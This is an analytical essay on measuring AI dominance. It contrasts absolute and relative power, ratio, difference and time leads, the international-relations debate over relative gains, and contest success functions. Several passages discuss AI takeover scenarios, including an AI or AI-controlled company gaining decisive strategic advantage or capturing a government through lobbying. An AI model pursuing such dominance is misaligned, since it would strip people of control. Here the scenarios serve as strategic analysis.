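# Absolute and Relative Power in Judging AI Dominance

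## Two ways to measure an AI's power

Absolute power and relative power are two measures of the strength of an AI system, or of the company or state that controls it. Absolute power is what an actor can bring about, regardless of its rivals' strength. Relative power is its strength compared with that of rivals who could resist it. People switch between the two meanings in everyday talk, which causes few problems because an actor whose absolute power has grown over the past year has usually also gained on at least one rival.

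Confusing absolute power with relative power does more harm in AI, because rivals are improving too. Suppose a company's systems become ten times more productive within a year, and its competitors' systems do the same. The company can now do things it could not do before, but it may be no better able to beat its competitors. Whether an AI is dominant because of what it can do or because others cannot match it depends partly on the task. A system that can design a new vaccine can do so whether or not a better system exists elsewhere, but a system that makes money by trading shares will earn much less once other traders have one as good.

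### A relative idea that looks like a level

The best-known term for AI dominance is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has this advantage once it obtains "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the research group Forethought on economic growth after advanced AI.

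The level of power an AI needs to dominate the world depends on what everyone else has, although the word "level" suggests a fixed threshold. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the standard example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an army of 1914, with its machine guns and field artillery, could have destroyed any force in the year 1000 but would not last long against a modern air force, even though its absolute power is the same in both cases.

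Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as a historical case. A few hundred men under Cortés, and later under Pizarro, brought down large empires. Others objected that the Spanish took rulers hostage, carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and recruited local rebels who far outnumbered them. These objections count against superior weapons as the whole explanation, but they are consistent with Bostrom's phrase "technological and other advantages". Either way, the invaders were a negligible force by the European standards of their day, and were strong only relative to the empires they fought.

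Later writers have revised the definition to make the comparison more explicit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with foreign governments' fears of a country that gets powerful AI first, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, as well as secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* drops the requirement for a particular level of power. Instead, an actor has the advantage if it can keep developing its technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and if it might plausibly choose to do so.

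The condition about choice departs from Bostrom, who separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so. Pimpale adds it to account for cases like a weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity. A terrorist group might use such a weapon but a democracy would not, so it could be decisive for the group and useless to the democracy. This is a fair point about danger, but it makes for an awkward measure of power, because an election could then change a country's power even if its weapons stayed the same.

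*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states the relative question most exactly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The capability levels of AI systems can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. People who want their country to race for AGI seem to assume that at some level N an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with a weaker one, including a rival at level N−1. The paper proposes instead that progress is more continuous and that no single step gives so large an advantage. So the dispute is over the size of the gap between neighbouring levels. Both sides can agree that an AI at level N would be astonishing by present standards, but that level alone gives its owner no advantage over a rival who has also reached N.

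Bostrom used both kinds of measure, sometimes in the same chapter. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one such chapter, he set a severe relative test for "superpowers": an AI's skill at hacking, strategy or technology research qualifies only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The same chapter contains an absolute test, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities passes it if a patient, well-coordinated actor with those capabilities and no opponents could go on to take over much of the reachable universe. Bostrom thought this threshold was low enough that present human intelligence already clears it. Yet no one on Earth can dominate the planet, mostly because anyone who tried would face opponents.

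### Power to, power over

Political theorists have long had a version of this argument. Some understand power as the capacity to produce outcomes ("power to"), while others understand it as one person's hold over another ("power over"). In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) finds both views in Thomas Hobbes. In 1640 Hobbes wrote that power is simply the "excesse" of one man's power above another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. In 1651 he described power as the means to obtain some future good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) reports that theorists still disagree about how the two concepts are related, with some treating power over others as a special kind of capacity and others holding that the two are fundamentally different.

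Abizadeh's analysis of social power applies well to AI. He defines an agent's social power as its capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. An absolute measure is enough unless someone resists, in which case the measure has to include those who do.

In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), David Baldwin similarly complained that scholars of international politics kept confusing power with the resources that can produce it, such as armies. A claim that nation A has power over nation B is about B as well as A, and it means little unless it specifies which parts of B's behaviour A can change. The same confusion can arise in measures of national AI power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how countries build up their AI, assumes that a nation's power in this field depends on its total computing capability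 in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations a second). This is a measure of resources, and it would stay the same if every other country's computers vanished. Rivals enter the model later, as a reason governments might start to watch relative AI power and fall into an arms race.

Counting an AI's resources does not measure how much power they give it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer and people to a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. In the arithmetic below, "strength" means whatever counts in the contest, and identifying it can take most of the effort.

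### Ratio, difference and time

There are three relative measures of how far ahead the leader is. The ratio lead is the leader's strength divided by the follower's. The difference lead is the leader's strength minus the follower's. The time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

Suppose two actors have strengths of 2 and 1, measured in units that can be added, such as robots or trillions of dollars of output. If progress makes both ten times stronger, their strengths become 20 and 10. The ratio stays at 2, while the difference grows from 1 to 10. These strengths alone are not enough to calculate the leader's lead in time, which depends on how fast the follower is growing.

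| Measure | At strengths 2 and 1 | At strengths 20 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio lead | 2 | 2 |
| Difference lead | 1 | 10 |
| Time lead, if the follower doubles every year throughout | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time lead, if the follower doubles every year at first and every month later | 1 year | 1 month |
| Time lead, if the follower always adds 1 unit a year | 1 year | 10 years |

If the follower grows by a steady percentage, the time lead depends on the ratio and equals the number of doublings between the two multiplied by the time one doubling takes. If the follower grows by a steady amount, the time lead is the difference divided by that amount. An observer could therefore accurately report that the lead has stayed the same, grown tenfold, or shrunk to a twelfth of its earlier size, depending on the measure.

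People use all three measures in arguments about AI, often without naming them. Forethought uses ratios. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will stay eight times the size, while the gap in dollars doubles each time the two economies double. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim about time from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He reasoned that a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If AI improved more slowly, the same lead would matter very little.

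Confusing the two measures can reverse a conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull decisively ahead even if AI progress was gradual and spread across many competitors. In a follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of the argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. If one project has 100 ideas that it keeps secret and another has 10, the first leads by 90 ideas. Its lead in clock time is how long the second will take to have access to as many ideas as the first has now, which might be three years. One lead can grow while the other stays the same. In Kokotajlo's example, two identical cars enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart and accelerate. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. After separating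 the two kinds of lead, Kokotajlo thought the core argument supported something close to the opposite conclusion.

People in AI often measure a lead in time because ratios and differences need a unit, and general capability, unlike computing power and economic output, doesn't have one. Nobody knows what it would mean for one model to be exactly twice as capable as another, and a ten-point gap on a test may be trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other. To state a time lead, one only has to recognise when the follower's system matches what the leader has today. But a time lead is a forecast, and events can prove it wrong. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a competitor with the necessary skills could catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Such a theft could erase an apparent two-year lead within days.

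### Ahead of whom?

The actor may be an AI system acting on its own behalf, a company, a state or a coalition of states. The three measures apply to each in the same way, but the actor's size and its list of rivals vary, and these can matter more than the choice of measure.

Even a very large absolute gain may not give a small actor much relative power. In the discussion that Grace opened, one participant argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would not have to outproduce the whole world to dominate it, since being stronger than the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even if AI made the project 10,000 times more productive, it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. Overtaking only the world's militaries would take a smaller gain, but a project made 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller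 than those militaries. Grace added that as long as most of an AI project's improvement comes from outside the project, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate.

Rivals can also combine. If the leader in the worked example had three followers instead of one, each with a strength of 1, it would be twice as strong as any of them but weaker than the three together. Forethought applies this point to real economies. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A coalition can also hold the lead itself, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. The view that Kokotajlo set out to oppose rests partly on the idea that coalitions of rivals would form to offset any advantage the front-runner had.

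Some of the actors operate inside others, which makes their power harder to compare. In the *Review*, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government rather than fighting a war against it. The company does this through lobbying and activism that AI has made far more effective, and by then it may itself be controlled by AI systems that it built or bought. On every measure given here, such a company would look weak beside the state until it gained the state's strength as well. Its relevant rivals would be the other groups competing for influence over the same government.

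Choosing between absolute and relative power can also mean choosing between policies. By Forethought's reasoning, if the American government blocked its companies from selling advanced AI technology abroad, it would lower the country's GDP but raise its share of future world GDP. Scholars of international relations discuss this trade-off as a question of relative gains. Whether a larger share of a smaller total is worth having depends on what a country can do with that share. Which measure, if either, predicts who wins a conflict? And how does general progress in AI, which strengthens both leader and follower, affect each measure?

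## The relative-gains debate in international relations

Relative gains are what one party gains from a deal compared with what the other gains. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, scholars of international relations disagreed about how much governments care about them. Realists hold that states must look after their own safety because no authority stands above them. Neoliberal institutionalists think that treaties and international organisations allow self-interested states to cooperate far more than realists expect. Both sides accepted that states live in "anarchy", which here means only that no world government exists to enforce promises. They were trying to work out when a state that is growing stronger has reason to object that a rival is growing faster.

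### Who will gain more?

The best-known statement of the realist view is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wrote that when two states could both gain by cooperating, a state that feels insecure has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the benefits split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz therefore argued that even large gains for both sides will not lead them to cooperate while each fears what the other will do with its new strength.

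Waltz claims that an insecure state minds a partner's larger share out of fear, not envy. If the partner could never use that share against it, the state would have no reason to mind. Later realists sometimes dropped this condition, which caused much of the confusion that followed.

Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, assumed instead in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states are egoists, meaning that another state's gain or loss makes no difference to them in itself. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gave institutionalists their most famous evidence, a set of computer tournaments in which programs played a simple game against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It would have failed if programs had been judged by whether they beat each opponent, because it never defects first and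 so can never finish a match ahead. It won because it drew so many opponents into cooperating that it had the highest total score.

The game in those tournaments was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, an essay by a political scientist, gives a typical set of payoffs. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

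The players may not achieve the savings shown in this comparison. If both know that the third round is the last, both will defect in it, which removes the reason for restraint in the second round and then in the first. Cooperation needs an open-ended future that the players care about. Suppose a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who cheats saves 1 now and loses an extra 4 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain as long as the player values each round at least a fifth as highly as the one before. Most governments are more patient than that, which is why institutionalists were hopeful. They gave international organisations the job of making cheating visible and keeping the game going.

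### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco objected that the institutionalists had left out the realists' main worry. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco argued that they had misread what realists mean by anarchy. They treated cheating as the chief obstacle to cooperation, but a state might turn down a deal that its partner would keep faithfully, because the partner would gain more from it. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists": their main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative position. He put the idea into a formula for the value, or utility, that a state places on a deal:

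U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is the state's sensitivity to gaps between them. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to state A and 5 to state B. A's utility from the deal is 3 − 2k. If k is 0, A cares only about its own gain and accepts. If k is 1, A's utility falls to 1 and it still accepts. Once k exceeds 1.5, A's utility is negative, and it rejects a deal that would have made it better off. In general, the state with the smaller payoff refuses once k is greater than V divided by (W − V). The gap adds to B's utility, which is 5 + 2k, so B always wants the deal.

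B can rescue the agreement by giving A some of its gains. If B hands over one unit, each side gets 4, and with no gap between them A accepts however large k is. A smaller transfer is often enough. When k is 2, A refuses the original terms but accepts if B hands over more than a fifth of a unit. Grieco expected states to bargain this way, seeking a division that roughly preserves the balance of capabilities they had before the deal. But compensation works only for benefits that can be transferred, and a partner that has learned to build jet engines in a joint project cannot give the knowledge back.

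Concern for relative gains also makes cheating more attractive, so a treaty between rivals can fail even if its terms are equal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cheats avoids a loss of 1 and inflicts a loss of 10 on the other player. If k is 0, the player does not care about the other's loss and will cooperate if they value the next round at least 20 percent as much as this one. That threshold rises to about 73 percent if k is 1 and 84 percent if k is 2.

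*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) identifies several of the formula's weaknesses. Lieshout accepted the basic tenets of realism but found Grieco too pessimistic. Grieco had neglected the status quo, meaning what a state can expect if it refuses a deal. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The formula covers this case only if V and W are measured from what each side would have without the deal, so that survival counts as an enormous V.

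Lieshout also noticed that Grieco's formula is inconsistent with his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains relatively more, even when this means giving up large absolute gains. But if a deal is worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, and k is 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout saw this as a flaw in the formula, but the flaw could equally be in the prose, because a state that refused every deal in which its partner did slightly better would have few partners. An advantage of the formula is that the state's decision depends on how large the gap is and how much the state minds it.

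The argument therefore depends mostly on k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher between long-standing adversaries and when a state could easily turn the gains into power. These conditions indicate roughly where to expect trouble, but they don't give k a value or explain why a gap should bother a state at all. Without that explanation, one can fit almost any behaviour after the fact by choosing a suitable k.

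### From preferences to constraints

Most earlier writers had traced the disagreement between realists and institutionalists to what states want. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints that states face. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute payoffs, as Keohane had assumed, but a state that gains more from cooperation may later be able to use its advantage in a fight. Each state takes that possibility into account when deciding whether to cooperate.

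An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. A and B each hold half of a territory worth 60, and a trade deal would give A 3 and B 5. Without the deal, the two would be evenly matched. Neither could profit by attacking, because it would use up resources in the fighting and could expect to end up with only the 30 it already holds. Suppose each unit by which B's gain exceeds A's adds 5 percentage points to B's chance of winning a war for the whole territory. (A formula that converts two sides' strengths into their chances of winning is called a contest success function.) B's gain from the deal exceeds A's by 2, so B's chance would rise to 60 percent.

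B could then expect 36 from a war, minus its losses from fighting. If fighting costs each side 1 unit, B expects 35, which is 5 more than it has. B can therefore demand territory worth 5 in exchange for peace. A will agree, because ceding the territory leaves it with 25, while a war would leave it with an expected 23. A has now gained 3 from trade and lost 5 in territory. Foreseeing this, A refuses the trade deal, although it does not care about B's payoff for its own sake.

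| Cost of fighting, to each side | What B can later extract from A | A's net result from the deal | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | Refuse |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Either |
| 4 | 2 | +1 | Accept |
| 6 or more | 0 | +3 | Accept |

A's preferences are the same in every row. Only the cost of fighting changes, and this determines whether A behaves as realists or institutionalists would expect. The same pattern holds in Powell's model, where many of the differences between the two theories appear as special cases. According to an essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, cooperation generally has poor prospects when the cost of fighting is low and good prospects when it is high enough to deter, and globalisation is moving the world towards costs that deter. This may be true of trade between rich countries, but the cost of fighting also depends on weapons, and a new weapon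 can lower it quickly.

The figures also show where Grieco's k might come from. If fighting cost nothing, B could extract 6, and A's net result would be 3 − 6, or −3. Grieco's formula gives the same result when k is 3, which is the 5 percentage points that each unit of advantage adds to B's chance of winning, multiplied by the 60 units at stake. Here k is the amount A stands to lose later for each unit it falls behind now. Doubling the value of the territory would double k. When fighting is costly enough to remove the threat, A can ignore the gap and act as if k were 0.

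Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, considered this reading as a possible defence of Grieco. Economists call a formula a "reduced form" when it summarises the results of a fuller model without showing the steps, and Grieco's formula might be one. Powell doubted that Grieco saw it that way, because Grieco seemed to claim that any state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains. That claim is true only of some models. In the example of A and B, neither side's utility contains such a term, and A still turns the deal down.

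What diplomats can do about a government's concern for relative gains depends on whether it comes from preferences or constraints. If governments simply dislike gaining less than others, diplomats can do little except balance every deal. If governments fear what a stronger partner could do to them, anything that makes attack harder or more expensive will help, including better defences for the weaker side. The partner can then go on gaining more without causing alarm. A theory based on constraints also yields predictions about where relative gains should and should not matter, so it can be tested against evidence.

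The teaching essay with the prisoner's dilemma compares states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopoly or one of a thousand competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it faces, not by different goals. The essay says that scholars who argued over whether states "seek" absolute or relative gains were arguing over their own starting assumptions and had mistaken an effect for a cause.

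The same essay also makes a stronger claim that is harder to accept. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, it argues that all gains are relative, because states bargain over things they can divide, and a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. The claim holds for a fixed stretch of land. But in the trade deal worth 3 to A and 5 to B, the 8 units exist only if the two sides agree, so both gain from the deal even though dividing the units is zero-sum. A government could also reject the 3 because it hopes to get 5. This would look like a concern for relative gains, even though the government cares only about its own share.

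### More than two states

The discussion so far has covered only two states, where a gain for one can threaten only the other. Duncan Snidal (1991) examined what happens with more states in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He found that when there are only two, the pursuit of relative gains does obstruct cooperation, much as realists would expect. But a concern for relative gains makes much less difference if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma when they counted only absolute gains. The effect is weaker still with more than two states.

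A small calculation shows why. Suppose A cares only about how its gains compare with the average gain of all other states. Its deal with B still brings 3 to A and 5 to B, and everyone else gains nothing. In a world of two states, A falls behind by 2 and refuses. If there is a third state, A still loses ground to B but gains on the third state. The others gain 2.5 on average, so A comes out ahead by 0.5 and accepts. In a world of eleven states, the others' average gain is only 0.5, and A is ahead by 2.5.

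Refusing a deal is also riskier when B can make it with another state. If A turns B down in the three-state world and B makes the same deal with C, then B gains 5, C gains 3 and A gains nothing. A is now 4 behind the average of the other two, a worse relative position than it would have had as B's partner. A state that cares most about its relative position may therefore have to cooperate more, to keep others from making deals without it.

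The weakness of this calculation is that it averages across all other states as if they were equal rivals, when a government usually has only one or two rivals in mind. In the Cold War, the United States would have cared much more about how a deal with the Soviet Union changed its position against the Soviet Union than about how it changed its position against Portugal. If A fears only B, adding nine more states to the world does not change A's problem, unless some of them would help A resist B. Snidal allowed for this, concluding that relative gains cannot support the general realist case against cooperation but may still affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are the most important actors.

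Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in a three-way exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He charged that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with another proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states rises, this time without the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Neither Snidal nor Powell claimed to have refuted realism, and both presented their work as part of a theory that would draw on both schools and pay attention to context.

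Ten years later, James Mosher reopened Snidal's result by questioning two largely unnoticed assumptions in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003). Earlier work assumed that states compare gains in absolute amounts, but Mosher argues that they compare percentages. It also assumed that additional states appear from nowhere, whereas new states usually form when an existing state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

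Measuring gains in percentages can reverse the judgment of a deal. Suppose one state has a strength of 100 and another has 20, and an agreement adds 5 to each. The gains are equal, so the gap in Grieco's formula is zero and gives neither state a reason to object. But the larger state has grown by 5 percent and the smaller one by 25 percent. The larger state's difference lead is still 80, but its ratio lead has fallen from 5 to 4.2. If its government cares about ratios, it would see the agreement as a bad bargain.

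The problem is more persistent when states break up. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 100, and a deal between them adds 3 percent to A and 5 percent to B. If B splits into two states, each with a strength of 50, a deal with one of them might be half as large, adding 1.5 (1.5 percent) to A and 2.5 (5 percent) to its partner. The gap widens from 2 percentage points to 3.5, even though there are more states. Mosher found that, on these assumptions, concern for relative gains can keep obstructing cooperation under many conditions as states multiply. Mosher also used the analysis to make predictions about mergers such as the European Union.

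Snidal and Mosher can't settle the matter by counting states, because they are counting different things. A deal that leaves third parties behind is good for a state if its safety depends on its share of all the power in the world, but third parties are irrelevant if its safety depends on the ratio of its power to a single neighbour's. Lieshout argued that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to uneven gains. A state that is still 4.2 times as strong as its neighbour after an agreement may see no new danger, but it would worry more if the same agreement took it from slightly ahead to slightly behind.

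### American policy towards Japan

The best-known empirical test came from relations between the United States and Japan at the end of the Cold War. Japan was an ally, but its firms were catching up with or overtaking American firms in one advanced industry after another. Many Americans thought this threatened more than company profits. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued that competitiveness had to be debated as a matter of national security, because relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power.

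Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined how the American government responded to Japan in three industries. The first was military aircraft. The two countries had agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16, but critics in Washington said the agreement would help Japan build an aircraft industry to rival the American one. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement to secure more of the work for American firms and restrict the transfer of technology. The second was commercial satellites, where the United States pressed Japan to open its government purchases to foreign suppliers. The third was high-definition television, where American companies asked for public support to match Japan's and the administration declined to provide it on any large scale.

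Mastanduno concluded that relative gains mattered, but unevenly. Officials worried about Japan's advance in all three industries, but the worry shaped policy on aircraft and satellites much more than on television. The international position of the United States was the same in each case and cannot explain this difference, so Mastanduno also looked inside the American government. Helping the television industry would have required a domestic industrial policy, which senior administration officials opposed on principle. In the other two industries, the government could act by making demands of Japan.

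These cases seem awkward for Powell. No one in Washington expected a war with Japan, so force was not a practical option, yet the government cared who gained more. Grieco could reply that k is above zero even between allies, as he had argued. But a lead can also cause losses for others through the market. In an industry where costs keep falling with experience and scale, a firm that wins most of the sales this year can undercut its competitors next year and eventually drive them out. A country whose aircraft makers closed for this reason would suffer an absolute loss without a war, and might later depend on a foreign supplier for parts of its own weapons. This explanation fits Powell's reasoning if "force" is replaced with any means by which today's advantage can take something from a rival tomorrow.

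The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations from a third. A government that demands a larger share of the work on a fighter aircraft would make the same demand whether it wanted the rival to have less or just wanted more for itself. The clearest sign of a real concern for relative gains is that a government gives up some benefit to deny the rival a larger one. The restrictions on technology transfer come closer to this than the demands for more work do, because they put a jointly beneficial project at risk. Even so, three industries and one pair of countries are a narrow basis for a general law.

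Research on individuals gives a similarly mixed answer. *Motivations for choice*, a study of the salience of relative gains in international politics, compared the realist assumption that people are obsessed with relative gains with the institutionalist assumption that absolute gains often motivate them. How much relative gains mattered varied with a person's beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the context. People also followed rules that neither school had made central to its theory, such as dividing things fairly. A theory of constraints would predict the variation by opponent and context, but the variation by personal belief is harder for it to explain, unless people's beliefs differ mainly over how dangerous the opponent is.

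### Arming to keep the peace

The example of A and B treated what a state gives up by using force as fixed. Later work examined the threat of force more closely. States choose how much to arm, which changes both the danger they face and the value of peace. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993), two states repeatedly decide whether to attack each other and how to divide their resources between things they value for their own sake and military power, which is useful only because of the other state. Powell identified conditions under which neither attacks, so peace can last without a world government, although both keep spending on arms.

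James Fearon built on this approach a quarter century later in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In his model, states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to a point that he calls the war constraint. If they disarmed further, one of them would do better by attacking. The constraint depends on the states' own choices and circumstances, and how tight it is determines how much they must spend on arms.

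Arming to deter an attack also makes peace less valuable, which makes war more tempting. Suppose each of two states has an income of 50 a year and spends 10 of it on weapons. Peace is then worth 40 a year to each. A war that either side is equally likely to win would give the winner an income of 100 and no rival to arm against, so war is worth 50 a year on average, before counting the destruction. If each state needed to spend only 2 on weapons, peace would be worth 48, and war would be much less tempting. When a state spends more on weapons, peace is worth less to it, so its rival must arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too.

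Fearon contrasts this feedback loop with the usual account of the security dilemma, in which states content with what they have still arm because they cannot tell whether others are content too. In Fearon's model, two governments could understand each other's aims perfectly and still spend heavily on weapons, because each knows what the other would do if it had the chance. Greater trust or better information about intentions would not remove this expense, but making attack less profitable could.

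In Fearon's model, it matters little whether states want absolute or relative gains. States want to consume as much as they can, which is an absolute aim, but to achieve it they have to watch each other's weapons. How closely they watch depends on the war constraint. The model therefore treats Waltz's insecure states and Keohane's self-interested ones as the same states under different conditions.

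The debate established that relative standing matters to the extent that the side ahead can convert its lead into absolute losses for others. How much it matters depends on how far the lead improves that side's chances in a conflict, what it could take by winning, and what would be lost in the fighting. A government deciding whether to sell advanced AI chips to a rival needs estimates of all three, and it can't get them from the size of its lead alone. Falling behind does other countries little harm if a rival uses better AI only to cure its own citizens' diseases. But if the rival can use the same systems to disable their power grids or bankrupt their main industries, it may be worth giving up a great deal of trade to prevent even a small lead.

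## How a lead in strength turns into winning

The earlier example of a trade deal between A and B assumed that each unit of advantage added 5 percentage points to B's chance of winning a war. That rule is simple, but an advantage of more than 10 units would put B's chance above 100 percent. Economists who study conflict mostly use two other contest success functions, which always give a chance between 0 and 100 percent. Under both, the stronger side is more likely to win, but the two functions give very different chances when both sides grow.

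### Two formulas

The older formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort that companies and interest groups put into winning favours such as a monopoly from the government. If the leader has strength a and the follower has strength b, the leader's chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The number m sets how much an advantage counts. When m is 1, the leader's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. That chance is about 0.67 whether the strengths are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. Economists call this the ratio form because the result depends only on the ratio lead.

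Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the chance of winning might depend on the difference lead instead, a possibility that the rent-seeking literature had ignored. In the difference form,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − b)))

Here exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x, and k has the same role as m in the ratio form. If k is 0.5, the leader's chance of winning is 0.62 when the strengths are 2 and 1, and 0.99 when they are 20 and 10.

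| Formula | Leader's chance at 2 and 1 | Leader's chance at 20 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ratio form, m = 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Difference form, k = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Difference form, k = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

If progress makes both sides ten times stronger, the leader's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio form, but it can rise to near certainty under the difference form. If progress instead adds the same amount to each side, the leader's chance changes only under the ratio form. For example, adding 10 to each side turns strengths of 2 and 1 into 12 and 11. The leader's chance then falls from 0.67 to 0.52 under the ratio form with m at 1, but stays at 0.62 under the difference form with k at 0.5.

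A large m makes even a modest ratio lead decisive. At m = 5, a side twice as strong as its rival wins 97 percent of the time. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, however small its lead. A leader that wins nearly every time could therefore be in a contest of either form. Telling the forms apart would require observing the same ratio lead at several scales.

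In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) compared the two forms by asking whether 2,000 fighters facing 1,000 have the same chance of winning as two facing one. The ratio form implies that they do. The difference form implies that 1,001 fighters facing 1,000 have the same chance as two facing one, which is hard to believe of most battles. But the ratio form's implication is also open to doubt, since a force of 2,000 may be able to use its numbers better than a pair can. Hwang found no consensus on which form was more plausible, and built a more general formula that includes both as special cases.

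### Where luck comes in

The two forms make different assumptions about luck. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a contest in which each side's performance depends on its strength and on chance, and the side that performs better wins. If luck adds to strength or subtracts from it, and is typically the same size however strong the two sides are, the result is the difference form. When both sides grow tenfold, the gap between them grows tenfold too, and the luck that might have saved the follower becomes too small to matter. If luck multiplies strength, it grows along with the two sides, and the result is the ratio form. (Both results also need luck to follow a particular probability distribution.)

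A research race can fit the ratio form exactly. Suppose two laboratories are competing to design the best battery. Each unit of strength lets a laboratory try one design, every design is equally likely to be the best, and the best design wins the market. A laboratory that tries 2 of the 3 designs has a two-thirds chance of finding the best one, and so does a laboratory that tries 20 of 30. If progress lets both laboratories try ten times as many designs, the winning battery will be better, but each laboratory's chance of winning will stay the same.

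Chess ratings use the difference form. A player's expected score depends on how many rating points separate the two players, so a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76 whether the players are beginners or masters. The same contest can take the ratio form if strength is measured differently. If each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds the same number of rating points, the chance of winning can be described correctly by either the difference in points or the ratio of computing power. Jia and Skaperdas note that taking logarithms of strength generally turns one form into the other.

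General capability in AI has no natural unit, so we can't say whether shared progress helps the leader without specifying what is growing and how it affects the contest. If computing power grows tenfold on both sides and the chance of winning depends on the ratio of their computing power, the leader gains nothing. If the chance of winning depends on the difference instead, the leader gains a great deal, because the difference also grows tenfold.

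### Battles, refuges and surrender

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles under nearly ideal conditions, where the ground is uniform, both sides have full information, and weapons never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A tank battle on an open plain is closer to the first, and a guerrilla war in the mountains is closer to the second.

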